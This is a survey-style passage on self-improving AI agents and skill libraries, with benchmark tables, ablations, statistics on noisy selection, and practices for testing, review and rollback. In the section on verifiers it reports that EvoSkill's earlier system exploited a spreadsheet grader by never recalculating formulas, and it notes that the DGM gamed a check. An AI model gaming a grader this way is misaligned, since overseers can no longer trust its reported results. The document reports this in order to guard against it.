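An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Suppose the archive holds an agent that scores 50% and has four children, and two agents without children that score 40% and 20%. Their chances are 24%, 65% and 11%. Even the weakest agent has some chance, because a change that lowers the score may make a better change possible later. The final agent in the SWE-bench run had two ancestors that scored lower than their parents.

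After 80 rounds, the DGM's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages. The Polyglot result is better evidence of general improvement because it covers the full benchmark, including many tasks the search hadn't used. The SWE-bench result comes from a subset of at most 200 tasks that also guided the search. Zhou and colleagues warn that using related tasks to make changes, choose between them and report the result can make adaptation to one evaluator look like general progress. On SWE-bench, o1 was also given the benchmark's private tests when it diagnosed a failure. Zhang, Hu and colleagues inspected the code and logs and found no sign of memorised answers, although the DGM did game a different check, which a later section covers.

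Many of the changes were ordinary engineering. The final SWE-bench agent could view selected lines of a file and replace a single piece of text. It tried again if its repair was empty or changed only test files. It also generated several repairs and used another model call to pick the best. Better agents generally cost more to run, so some of the gain may come from extra computation.

One search run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Testing one agent on 60 tasks cost about $350 on SWE-bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but $5 on Polyglot with o3-mini.

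The table compares the DGM with reduced versions on the tasks used in the search.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the highest-scoring agent, as SICA does | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the starting agent made every edit, much as in Meta Agent Search, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points. Most of the DGM's 30-point gain therefore didn't require the editor to improve. The other 11 points are evidence that a better editor helped. So is the share of new agents that could still edit code, which was 51.3% with the full DGM and 32.5% with the fixed editor. Three runs of the full DGM on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the 10-point gap there is probably not just noise. However, each version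 ran for the same number of rounds, not on the same budget. A SWE-bench run with the fixed editor cost about $10,000, less than half as much as one with the full DGM.

The DGM could not change the model's weights, the diagnosis step, the rule for choosing parents, the tests or how the archive worked.

OpenAI, which created SWE-bench Verified, said in February 2026 that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. Its audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training and that some tests reject correct solutions. The DGM's 50.0% and SICA's 53% are therefore poor estimates of how many unfamiliar bugs these agents could fix. The DGM's 30-point rise is stronger evidence of improvement, because the first and last agents used the same model and faced the same tests. A better scaffold could still have helped the model use solutions it had memorised. Zhang,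 Hu and colleagues also tested on Polyglot, partly because models were less likely to have trained on it. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score.

### Choosing parents by their descendants

An agent that repairs software well may still make poor edits to itself. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) therefore judges a potential parent by how well its descendants perform. It adds up the successes and failures of each agent and all its descendants, a group biologists call a clade. In this invented example, the starting agent has two children, A and B, each of which has two children.

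| Agent | Parent | Tasks solved | Solved by the agent and its descendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Starting agent | 6 of 10 | 11 of 30 |
| A1 | A | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| A2 | A | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| B | Starting agent | 4 of 10 | 17 of 30 |
| B1 | B | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| B2 | B | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

A has the better score, so the DGM would choose it 2.7 times as often as B. But A's children do worse than A, while B's children do better than B.

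HGM chooses a parent by Thompson sampling, a method that balances good results against uncertainty. For each clade with s successes and f failures, it draws a random number from the distribution Beta(1 + s, 1 + f). The agent whose clade has the highest draw becomes the parent. Another setting controls how much the draws vary. The average draw is 18/32, or 0.56, for B and 12/32, or 0.38, for A, and B's draw is higher than A's more than nine times in ten. B1 has a higher average than B, 0.67, but its draws vary more because it has only ten results.

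HGM also decides whether to test an existing agent or create a new one. It creates an agent when N^α is at least the number of agents it already has, where N is the number of test results so far and α is a setting between 0 and 1. With α at 0.6, 200 results allow about 24 new agents.

*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* describes a theorem that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true potential of every clade would be enough to imitate the original Gödel machine. HGM only estimates this potential from limited tests, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that its edits are improvements.

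### Comparing several trajectories

The DGM and HGM usually base an edit on one failed trajectory, which may reveal more about that task than about the agent. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds two kinds of edit based on comparisons. In the first, an agent reads its own trajectories from two tasks and looks for a common weakness. In the second, it compares its failure with another agent's attempt at the same task, whether or not that attempt succeeded, and adapts the useful behaviour to its own code without copying the other agent's files.

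The Mendel Gödel Machine (MGM) and HGM each ran 200 tests and made 24 new agents, using the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. On 60 Polyglot tasks, the score rose from 50.8% to 77.9% with HGM and 93.2% with MGM. On 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks, it rose from 68.3% to 73.3% with HGM and 78.3% with MGM, a difference of only three tasks. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software faults, HGM's Polyglot scaffold scored 13.3%, below the starting scaffold's 16.7%, while MGM's scored 26.7%.

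The ablations suggest caution about the exact size of the gains. Without comparisons between agents, MGM scored 74.6% on Polyglot, below HGM's 77.9%, even though HGM makes neither kind of comparison. Differences of a few points may therefore depend on the particular run, and Liu, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that costs limited how many runs they could do.

### Making the improver editable

The DGM is based on the assumption that an agent that gets better at its work also gets better at changing itself. This makes sense for programming, but an agent that gets better at reconciling invoices doesn't necessarily get better at rewriting Python. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts two agents in one editable program. A task agent does the work, and a meta agent changes the program, including its own code. The resulting system, DGM-Hyperagents (DGM-H), keeps the DGM's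 archive but removes its fixed diagnosis step.

The researchers ran each method five times and report median scores on held-out tasks. In the paper-review task, the agent predicts whether a conference accepted a paper. In the robot task, it writes a reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot to raise its body as high as possible.

| Method | Paper review | Robot reward |
|---|---|---|
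| Starting agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Original DGM | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| DGM with instructions adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| DGM-H with a fixed meta agent | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| DGM-H | 0.710 | 0.372 |

DGM-H did significantly better than both the original DGM and the version with a fixed meta agent. Its lead over the hand-adapted DGM was not statistically significant, so making the meta agent editable may mainly save human work. The starting score of zero in paper review is misleading because the model's answers were in the wrong format, and part of the gain came from fixing that.

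The researchers tested whether a learned improver helps in a new domain by using meta agents from the paper-review and robot runs to develop agents for grading olympiad mathematics. They kept each meta agent's code fixed and gave it 50 rounds. The original meta agent had a median gain of 0.0, and the transferred ones had 0.620. Transferring only the task agents gave a gain of 0.100, so most of the benefit came from the improvers. During the earlier runs, the meta agents had added a record of scores and a memory of which changes had worked, which are useful for any task.

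This is the clearest evidence that an agent can learn to improve agents in a domain it hasn't practised. However, the starting agent for mathematics also scored zero because of its output format, and the original meta agent usually failed to overcome this. The test doesn't show how much a transferred improver would help an agent that already worked.

MetaSkill-Evolve applies a similar idea to written skills. Each branch of its search has a task skill and a meta-skill, which guides how the system analyzes trajectories and writes changes. The system revises both skills with the same procedure, but revises the meta-skill less often. It raised held-out accuracy over the bare model by 23.5 points on OfficeQA, 16.1 on SealQA (a set of search questions) and 1.9 on ALFWorld. Those gains include the benefit of having any skill at all, but the system also beat a version that revised only the task skill.

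### Do the gains compound?

Gains compound only if each improvement makes later ones larger or easier to achieve. A rising score isn't enough to show this, because an editor that never changes can also raise the score.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested this by continuing the mathematics experiment for 200 rounds and letting the meta agents change themselves. Runs that began with the transferred agents reached 0.640 and runs that began from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. The earlier learning seems to have given the transferred agents an early advantage that shrank as the other runs caught up. The researchers conclude that their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

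The improver also had less effect when the task agent was already good. Starting with an expert-designed grading program, DGM-H raised accuracy on the full mathematics benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%. In early experiments, the system wrote its own rules for choosing parents, and these did better than random choice but worse than hand-designed rules, according to The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving*.

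Darzi and colleagues tested more strictly how much a search gains for a given budget. They gave every method the same number of test runs (9,280 on Polyglot and 8,496 on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval), repeated each search 12 times, and scored the chosen agent on held-out tasks. The table gives the average percentage solved.

| Agent | Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval+ | Sonnet 4.5, Polyglot | GPT-4o, HumanEval+ | GPT-4o, Polyglot |
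|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting scaffold | 82.3 | 57.4 | 81.2 | 22.0 |
| Best of 96 early edits | 85.1 | 60.6 | 82.8 | 24.2 |
| HGM's choice of parents | 86.5 | 64.0 | 85.1 | 25.7 |
| Edits ranked in advance | 86.6 | 65.2 | 87.0 | 28.4 |

The early edits were at most two steps from the starting scaffold. HGM's longer search did only 1.4 to 3.4 points better than the best of them, so there is little sign that improvements compounded. HGM's total gains, between 3.7 and 6.6 points, were also much smaller than the DGM's. One likely reason is that Darzi and colleagues started with a scaffold that already ran tests and retried once, whereas the DGM's first agent had to overwrite a whole file to change one line.

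The last row shows the paper's own method, which uses the 96 early edits to learn a simple formula for predicting whether an edit will help. The formula uses the parent's score and eight numbers that summarise the text of the edit. Its predictions matched the measured results only loosely. With GPT-4o on HumanEval+, the method scored 1.9 points higher than HGM's, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.9 to 4.7.

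A search can also appear to improve because its agents adapt to the tests used to select them. Darzi and colleagues describe how AIDE² guards against this by keeping a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation. Benchmarks can also hide real improvement when agents approach the maximum score. MGM's 93.2% on Polyglot leaves little room for later gains, so even a system that was getting better at improving would appear to level off.

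### A better scaffold or a better model?

None of these systems trains a new model. An improved scaffold can help a model use abilities it already has, but replacing the model can have a larger effect. Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran the DGM's starting and final agents with different models, so readers can compare the two effects.

| Benchmark and model | Starting scaffold | Final scaffold |
|---|---|---|
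| Polyglot, o3-mini (used in the search) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench, o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

On Polyglot, replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the starting scaffold raised the score slightly more than self-editing did over 80 rounds. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the final scaffold scored only 1.3 points higher than the starting one. Zhang, Hu and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that the improvements carry over to other models, but a gain this small could be noise.

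The pattern was the opposite on SWE-bench, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than its predecessor in the starting scaffold but scored three times as high in the final one. MGM's SWE-bench scaffold similarly raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score from 45.0% to 75.0%. In both cases, the starting scaffold probably kept the model from using much of its ability.

A company can test a newer model in its existing scaffold with one evaluation, which costs much less than a search. But the SWE-bench results show that such a test can make a better model look useless, so the company should also try the model in at least one other well-made scaffold.

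## Testing, approving and reversing an agent's changes to itself

The Darwin Gödel Machine tried its rewrites on benchmark tasks, where a bad version mostly wasted money. When an agent edits itself at work, its next version may pay suppliers or answer customers. A company therefore needs a procedure that stops most bad changes before release and limits the damage from the rest. For the credit-note skill, the steps could be:

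1. Record the evidence. The proposal links to the March trajectory and the accountant's correction.
2. Isolate the change. The agent edits a copy of its store and changes one thing at a time, so any difference in results has one likely cause.
3. Test the change on old and new tasks. The test includes held-out invoices and invoices that the agent already handles correctly, which reveal new errors.
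4. Review it. A person reads the change alongside the test results.
5. Release it to a few tasks. The new version handles one invoice in ten, and the old version handles the rest.
6. Watch the results, including corrections that arrive weeks later.
7. Promote the new version to all invoices, or roll it back.

A small trial catches common faults but often misses rare ones. If the new version mishandles one invoice in 100, a trial of 50 invoices has a 61% chance of containing no such error. That chance falls to 5% only after about 300 invoices, so the company should keep checking for errors after promoting the new version.

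### What each kind of verifier can miss

| Verifier | What it checks | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Execution tests | Whether code runs and its output meets fixed rules | Requirements that nobody wrote a test for, and faults in the tests |
| Model judge | Whether a trajectory or result looks right | Mistakes that the judge shares with the agent |
| Held-out tasks | Whether the change helps on unfamiliar tasks | Rare cases, small effects and later changes in the work |
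| Later usefulness | Whether the agent does better in real work with the skill | Harm done before the results arrive, and easy tasks that flatter the skill |
| Human review | Whether the change makes sense and follows company policy | Effects that appear only when the agent runs |

An agent can also learn to exploit a faulty test. In *EvoSkill v2*, Huang, Nama and Alzubi (2026) describe how an earlier version of their skill-editing system found a defect in a spreadsheet benchmark. The grader compared each formula's stored value with the expected one without recalculating the formula. The system wrote a skill instructing the agent to repair the formula text and never recalculate. Held-out tasks with the same grader would not have exposed this exploit. The team's current grader recalculates every formula.

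Builders should therefore check the verifier too, for example by having accountants review a sample of the results it accepted. Published work often gives little help with this. The survey *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution* (Ding, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists verifier reliability among the details that some benchmark papers leave out.

### Having a model write the tests

Many tasks come without tests, so *CoEvoSkills* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) has a model write them. One session of the model writes a skill and uses it to do the task. A separate session, the verifier, receives the task's instructions, the input files and the output, but not the skill or the first session's reasoning. Withholding these makes the verifier less likely to repeat the first session's mistakes. The verifier writes tests for the output and explains any failures, and the first session then revises the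 skill.

Once the output passes these checks, the system runs the skill in a fresh environment against the benchmark's hidden tests, which return only a pass or a fail. If the skill fails, the verifier writes harder checks and the cycle continues, for at most five rounds of hidden tests and 15 repairs.

Claude Opus 4.6 passed 71.1% of 85 SkillsBench tasks with the finished skills, compared with 30.6% without a skill and 53.5% with expert-written skills. Most of the gain seems to come from checking, since first drafts did about as well as no skill. The pass rate rose to 44% after two rounds and 63% after three. Anthropic's skill for writing skills, which drafts and tests without a separate verifier, reached only 34.1%.

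Zhang and colleagues developed and evaluated each skill on the same task, so their result shows that repeated checking helps an agent master a known task, but it gives little evidence about new tasks. The pass-or-fail signal from the hidden tests also matters, and a company without known answers would not have it.

*SkillWeaver* (2025) describes web agents that explore a site and write reusable functions for it. The agents' success rate rose by a relative 31.8% on WebArena and 39.8% on real websites. These gains include the benefit of exploring the sites, so they do not show how much testing the functions added.

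### Counting repairs and regressions

An average score can hide new errors. A builder can find them by running the old and new versions on the same tasks and counting the repairs (tasks that only the new version got right) and the regressions (tasks that only the old version got right). The first credit-note skill had nine repairs and three regressions, for a net gain of six. The revised skill had eight repairs and no regressions, for a net gain of eight.

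The counts also show how strong the evidence is. If a skill made no real difference, each changed result would be equally likely to be a repair or a regression. A split at least as uneven as nine to three would then occur by chance 15% of the time, and a split of eight to none 0.8% of the time. The revised skill therefore has much better support, although its net gain is only two invoices larger. The company may also want to give a regression more weight than a repair, since accountants may have stopped checking invoices that the agent used to get right.

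The test set should cover every kind of work the skill might affect. *MultiEvoSkill* (2026) compares several ways of producing skills on five benchmarks. One of them, SkillGen, scored slightly higher than CoEvoSkills on WikiHow (54.6 against 53.9) but far lower on SpreadsheetBench (58.2 against 83.9).

### Why the best of ten candidates looks better than it is

Suppose an agent proposes ten versions of a skill, and each one really succeeds on 60% of tasks. The builder tests each version on its own random set of 50 tasks. The standard error of each score is

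√(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) = 0.069,

or about 7 percentage points. The highest of ten such scores is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true rate, which is about 11 points. The winner will therefore score around 71%, although it is no better than the others. If all ten versions faced the same 50 tasks, they would share some of their luck, and the winner's lead would usually be smaller.

The builder can correct for this by running the winner and the old version on 50 fresh tasks that played no part in the choice. The winner's expected score is now 60%, and the apparent gain disappears. The fresh set works only once, because a builder who tries another candidate on it after a disappointing result is selecting on that set too. Fifty tasks are also too few to confirm a small gain. If each version ran on separate random tasks, it would take about 770 tasks per version for a real gain of five percentage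 points to equal two standard errors. Running both versions on the same tasks usually reduces that number.

Many systems choose between versions with far fewer tasks. Alzubi, Provenzano and colleagues (2026), in *EvoSkill*, keep a small group of the best versions and let a new one in if it beats the weakest on validation tasks. For OfficeQA they had 17 validation questions, so one answer changed the score by about six points. With so few questions, a rule that keeps only higher-scoring versions would reject a real improvement from 60% to 65% about 45% of the time. It would accept a useless edit about 43% of the time. (Both figures assume that the two versions' results are independent.)

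EvoSkill still raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on the remaining OfficeQA questions from 60.6% to 65.8% in its best single search, and to 67.9% when the team merged skills from several searches. Each figure comes from one run. In a later comparison by Zhou, Wang and colleagues (*EVISKILL*, 2026), GPT-5.5's success rate on ScienceWorld, a simulator of science experiments, fell from 76.3% without a skill to 54.5% with EvoSkill. The drop occurred even though EvoSkill returns the version that did best on validation.

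EvoSkill's second version instead runs each training task three times and keeps every edit, because a noisy test can reject good ones. On 104 held-out spreadsheet tasks with three attempts each, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 126 of 312 attempts with the resulting skill set and 102 with SkillOpt's skill, which had to pass a validation test after every update. But EvoSkill v2 could also read the correct workbooks for its training tasks. When both systems were told only whether each attempt had passed, the totals were 105 for EvoSkill v2 and 107 for SkillOpt. The extra information seems to explain most of the lead, and keeping every edit did about as well as testing each one. Huang and colleagues could keep bad edits for a while because nobody relied on the skills during the search, but a company would still need a held-out test before release.

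### Replaying the evidence and comparing paired runs

An edit can raise the average score without fixing the fault it targeted. EviSkill therefore links every edit to an "evidence card", which contains the proposed correction and points to the exact trajectory steps that prompted it. The system recreates the situation just before those steps and lets the agent continue with the edited skill. A model then compares the old and new behaviour and accepts the edit, rejects it or sends it back for revision.

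At the first replay, the model did not accept 20.7% of the edits in ALFWorld, 41.8% in AppWorld and 42.5% in ScienceWorld, although all of them came from real trajectories. It accepted most of the edits it had sent back once they were revised, including 49 of 54 in ScienceWorld. Removing replay lowered success by 2.5 to 4.6 points, averaged over three GPT models.

The accepted edits form a new version, which must also beat the current one on validation tasks. If it fails, the system replays each edit separately and keeps the successful ones in a working copy, so that one bad edit doesn't cause the good ones to be discarded. Of 96 edits kept this way, 72.9% later entered the approved skill. Zhou and colleagues interpret this as evidence that rejected versions contain useful edits. The figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because when a later version passes, every edit in the working copy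 enters the approved skill, whether or not it helped.

*SELFEVOSKILL* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) revises skills without scores. An agent does the same task twice from the same starting files, once with the skill and once without. For example, the agent might send code straight to a project's main branch when the project requires a review first. If it does so in both runs, the skill may not be the cause. If it does so only with the skill, a model looks for the passage responsible and edits it. The system also derives fixed checks from the task's written requirements, such as a file's column names. If an edited skill fails a check or appears to make the agent's behaviour worse, the system restores the last accepted version.

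One skill for removing names from papers rejected any edit that left less than 80% of the text. The task required only 60%, so the skill blocked valid edits, and correcting the limit raised the task's score from 0 to 1. On 89 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 73.9% with the revised skills, 56.7% with the original expert-written ones and 40.9% with none. In a separate test with GLM-5.2, revisions based on comparing runs with and without the skill led to a score of 64.0%, versus 59.4% when both runs used the skill.

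These averages count the better of two results for each task. For the revised skills, the two results come from separately produced skills, and a user without the benchmark's tests could not tell which one to keep. The pairing result also depends on a difference of under five points. Still, running the agent once without the skill takes little compute, and it can prevent the system from attributing to a skill a mistake the agent makes anyway.

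### Version history and rollback

EvoSkill stores every version of an agent as a branch in Git, which programmers use to track changes to code. Each branch differs from its parent only in its skills and a few details, such as the system prompt, its ancestry and its validation score. A separate log records every proposal and its result, including rejected proposals. An engineer who finds a bad rule can use these records to trace where it came from and which later versions inherited it.

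Rollback is harder when skills depend on each other. Voyager's function for mining cobblestone calls its function for making a pickaxe. Suppose the agent changes the pickaxe function to return the number of pickaxes made, then rewrites the mining function to use that number. Restoring the old pickaxe function alone would break the mining function. The store therefore needs a record of which versions work together, so that a rollback can restore them as a group or trigger retests of everything that calls the restored skill.

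Some systems build rollback into their updates. Li describes the structural changes in PSN, which connects its skills in a graph, as edits validated by rollback. A system could automatically revert a change when recent success falls by more than 20% of its usual level. For an agent that normally succeeds on 80% of tasks, this would happen when the rate drops below 64%.

The rule's reliability depends on the number of recent tasks it covers. Over ten tasks, an agent that hadn't got worse would still fall below 64% about 12% of the time. Over 50 tasks, this would happen about once in 400 cases, but a real decline from 80% to 70% would trigger the rule only 14% of the time. An automatic rule like this is useful for catching a sudden failure, but the company also needs a longer record to detect a gradual decline.

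Restoring a file changes only what the agent does next. An accountant may already have acted on one of the false overpayment reports and asked the supplier for a refund. The company can find such cases if it labels every trajectory with the skill versions in use, as MetaClaw does. It also has to check anything the agent learned from those trajectories, since new skills may repeat the error. During the trial, the agent could prepare payments and messages for a person to send, because nobody can reliably take them back afterwards.

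### Review by people

Warp, which makes software for programmers and their agents, uses human review for an agent called Buzz. Warp's *Agents Need Feedback Loops, Not Perfect Prompts* explains that Buzz reads public mentions of the company, suggests whether to reply, and drafts a reply if one is needed. Employees write the final replies. They mark what they did with an emoji in the chat channel where Buzz posts its suggestions, and can add a comment. Once a day, Buzz compares its suggestions with what people did and drafts changes to its own skills.

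Buzz submits these changes as a pull request, a proposed edit to a set of files, and someone has to approve it before the changes take effect. The request includes the feedback, the principle that Buzz proposes to change and the exact difference between the old and new text. At first, Buzz tended to turn each correction into a narrow rule. For example, when someone said a reply sounded too much like marketing, it proposed never mentioning prices in the first sentence. Warp wrote a separate skill that teaches Buzz to look for the broader principle, such as starting with empathy when someone is complaining.

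Warp's *Build a self-improving agent* explains how to build a similar agent that sorts software issues. The agent may edit only one local skill file, not the shared one, and may not change the main branch directly. Under the guide's instructions, reviewers check whether the proposed principle applies beyond one case, whether the change stays within the permitted file and whether it improves the agent's reasoning, and they close any request that is too narrow.

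A readable change record also needs test results with examples of repairs and regressions, a list of the skills that depend on the changed one, and the version to restore if something goes wrong. Warp does not describe running a changed skill on past mentions before approval, and publishes no figures on whether approved changes improved Buzz's suggestions. A reviewer can recognise a bad principle by reading it, but can't reliably predict how a model will apply a good one. Automatic checks can test how a model applies a principle but can miss that the principle is bad. Gao and colleagues write that their checks do not replace human review before someone uses a revised skill outside a sandbox.

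Review also takes time. *Closing the Loop*, a Salesforce engineering post by Sechdeva, reports that the first request to add a skill took three days to approve and drew 12 comments on structure and six on conventions. The next contributor ran into the same 12 problems. At ten minutes each, 40 proposals a day would take one reviewer nearly seven hours. A reviewer with less time would have to skim them or approve them on trust, so approval would be weak evidence that a change was sound.

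Warp groups related feedback into one daily or weekly request, which reduces the number of decisions reviewers have to make. The invoice company could also use tests to discard weak proposals before anyone reads them, and automatically accept harmless changes, such as a new column order in an internal report. It should reserve its accountants' time for changes that affect payments, permissions or the tests.

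## Keeping the store usable as it grows

A skill can pass every test when the company approves it and still cause trouble a year later, because the agent has to pick it out from everything else in the store. In *SkillOps*, Song, Pu and Zhao (2026) use the programming term "technical debt" for such faults. A faulty entry may be harmless on its own but cause damage when the agent retrieves the wrong skill or combines two skills that no longer work together.

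The table lists common ways a store decays, with examples from the invoice company.

| Problem | Example | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | Three credit-note skills, written in different months | The same request loads a different skill each time |
| Contradictions | One skill looks back 60 days and another 90 | Results depend on which skill the agent loaded |
| Outdated steps | The credit-note skill after the paper supplier changed its billing | A reliable skill starts failing from a particular date |
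| Over-general rules | "Subtract all credit notes from this supplier" | The skill works on the case it came from and fails on others |
| Wrong skill retrieved | A customer-refund skill loads for a supplier refund | The agent loads skills and then ignores them |
| Detail lost in rewriting | "Subtract notes that cite the invoice number" becomes "check credit notes" | The text shrinks suddenly and old errors return |

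### Context collapse and itemized notes

The last problem in the table, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) call context collapse in *Agentic Context Engineering*, can happen in a single step. In their example, a model using the Dynamic Cheatsheet system rewrites all its notes as it works through a series of AppWorld tasks. By step 60 the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model rewrote them in 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored with no notes.

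One example can't show how often this happens, but any system that rewrites its whole store runs the same risk, because the model has to copy out every detail each time. Even if each rewrite kept a given detail 99% of the time, only about 55% of the details would survive 60 rewrites. A later section covers what happens when a safety rule is lost this way.

The paper's own method, ACE, stores its notes as separate items. Each item has an identification number and a count of how often it helped or misled the agent. One model plays three roles:

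1. The generator does the task and marks which items helped or misled it.
2. The reflector reads the trajectory and works out what the agent should learn from it.
3. The curator turns those lessons into a few new or corrected items.

Ordinary code then adds the items to the store. No model rewrites the whole text, so a new lesson about foreign currency can't damage the item about credit notes. The system also compares the items' embeddings to find and remove repetitions, either after each update or only when the notes no longer fit in the context window.

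With DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model, the average AppWorld score was 42.4% without notes, 46.4% with a prompt from GEPA and 59.4% with ACE. ACE reached 57.2% even when the reflector had no correct answers, because it could use error messages and other results of running code. When the agent learned during the test itself, ACE scored 59.5% if it had first practised on training tasks and 56.1% if it had not. Dynamic Cheatsheet scored 51.9%, so ACE led by 7.6 points with the practice and 4.2 without it.

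The separate reflector contributed little of the gain. ACE still scored 55.1% without the reflector or repeated passes through the training tasks, and adding back only the reflector raised the score to 56.8%.

ACE needs good feedback because itemized storage preserves wrong lessons as well as right ones. On two financial benchmarks, it raised the average score from 69.1% to 81.9% when it learned from training tasks with correct answers. When it learned while doing the tasks, without correct answers, accuracy at labelling items in financial documents fell from 70.7% to 67.3%.

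Zhang and colleagues argue that models work better with long, detailed notes than with summaries, although they accept that some tasks need only a short instruction. Caching makes long notes less expensive. In a test with OpenAI's service, 91.8% of the input tokens came from a cache, which cut input costs by 82.6%. But caching doesn't stop context rot, and Lee and colleagues' scaffold beat ACE at text classification with a much shorter context.

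Many software projects keep standing notes for coding agents in a file called AGENTS.md, which contains instructions that an agent reads at the start of every session. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) tested several coding agents on two sets of software tasks and found that these files did not significantly improve performance. The agents generally followed the instructions, so they tested and explored the code more thoroughly. This extra work uses tokens even when it doesn't lead to a correct repair.

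A team should therefore compare its agent's success and cost with and without the file, whether a person or a model wrote it. An agent that doesn't receive the file in its prompt may still find it in the project folder, which would spoil the comparison. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) avoids this by deleting the file from the folder in every condition and supplying the text separately. It also compares loading the whole file with retrieving only relevant pages.

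### Why similar skills are hard to tell apart

With staged loading, the agent chooses skills from a list of descriptions, and this choice gets harder as the list grows. In *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, Xiaoxiao Li (2026) gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini libraries of 5 to 200 invented skills and tasks that each had one correct skill. Both models chose correctly more than 90% of the time with up to 20 skills, but only about 20% of the time with 200.

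The results fit the formula

accuracy ≈ α / (1 + (n/κ)^γ),

where n is the number of skills, α is the accuracy with a small library, κ is the size at which accuracy halves and γ sets how sharply it falls. For GPT-4o-mini, κ was about 92 and γ about 1.7.

Yubo Li's survey attributes a much gentler decline to the same study. The table compares the survey's figures with values calculated from the formula for GPT-4o-mini, with α set to 0.97.

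| Number of skills | Formula in the January 2026 paper | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | about 92% | 96–98% |
| 32 | about 83% | 96–98% |
| 64 | about 63% | 92% |
| 128 | about 35% | 78% |
| 256 | Not tested | 64% |

The survey's figures may come from a later revision, since the January version tested no library larger than 200. Both sets of figures show accuracy falling as the library grows, but they differ too much for a builder to derive a safe maximum size from either.

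The study's design also explains part of the steep fall. Its 200 skills came from 40 categories with five skills each. A model that always found the right category and then guessed among the five would score 20%, which is about what both models scored with the full set. Both may have found the right category reliably and had trouble only with the near-duplicate skills within it.

A second experiment supports this. With 20 clearly different skills, both models chose correctly every time. When the 20 consisted of ten pairs with similar descriptions, such as adding numbers and averaging them, accuracy fell by 18 to 30 percentage points. With ten groups of three, GPT-4o was right 70% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 37%. A model that sees only descriptions can't tell which skill is right when two fit the request equally well. If the invoice store contains "adjust supplier totals" and "correct supplier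 balances", the agent has to guess which one handles credit notes.

The easiest remedy is to write clearer descriptions. Another is to arrange the skills in a hierarchy, so that the model first picks a group, such as supplier payments, and then a skill within it. In a test with at least 60 skills, this raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from about 45% to 83–85%, and GPT-4o's from about 63% to 72%. Some of the errors in this test would have been harmless, because the groups contained near-synonyms such as "Calculate Sum" and "Compute Total" and only one counted as correct. A hierarchy can also add errors. If the model picks the right group 95% of the time and the right skill within it 90% of the time, it finds the skill 86% of the time, and it usually can't recover from picking the wrong group.

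### Searching the full text

The information that distinguishes two skills is often in their instructions. *SkillRouter* (2026) tested this on about 80,000 skills and found that names and descriptions leave out details that matter when choosing a skill. Adding information from the full instructions to the descriptions recovered only part of the loss.

SkillRouter therefore searches in two stages. A fast model compares the task with the full text of every skill and returns a shortlist. A second model then examines the shortlist more closely and ranks the skills against one another. Near-duplicates also complicate training, because a skill marked as a wrong answer may do the same job as the right one. SkillRouter filters out such examples so that the search model doesn't learn to reject good matches. The better search also helped in tests with four coding agents.

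Ranking each skill separately can still fill the shortlist with five versions of one skill and leave out another that the task needs. *Beyond Top-k Skill Retrieval* (2026) adds a penalty for overlap between the chosen skills. With the penalty, retrieval included more of the required skills on SkillRouter's benchmark, especially for tasks that needed several. *The Router Within* (2026) argues that a separate search model understands a task less well than the agent's own model does, so it has the agent's model skim the whole library and then read only the best candidates in full.

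An agent may find the right skill and still not use it well. According to Yubo Li, agents tested on SRA, a benchmark with 26,262 skills, may load skills about as often when they don't need one as when they do.

### What happens without maintenance

Better search makes a cluttered store easier to use, but the clutter remains. Qiu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRefine*, describe an agent that also cleans its store. It extracts lessons, code and small specialist agents from every ten tasks. It counts how often the agent retrieves each item (r), uses it (u) and succeeds after using it (s), and computes the score

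(s/u) × log(1 + u) × (1 + u/r),

leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero. The three factors reward success, frequent use and accurate retrieval. At each review, AutoRefine deletes the lowest-scoring 20% of items and merges similar ones.

The maintenance test used TravelPlanner, a benchmark for planning trips with many constraints. Without pruning and merging, the store grew to 4.5 times the size. Yubo Li's survey reports that utilization fell from 0.71 to 0.08 and the pass rate from 35.6% to 31.1%. Utilization is probably the share of retrieved items that the agent went on to use, which would mean the agent did not use more than nine in ten of the items it retrieved.

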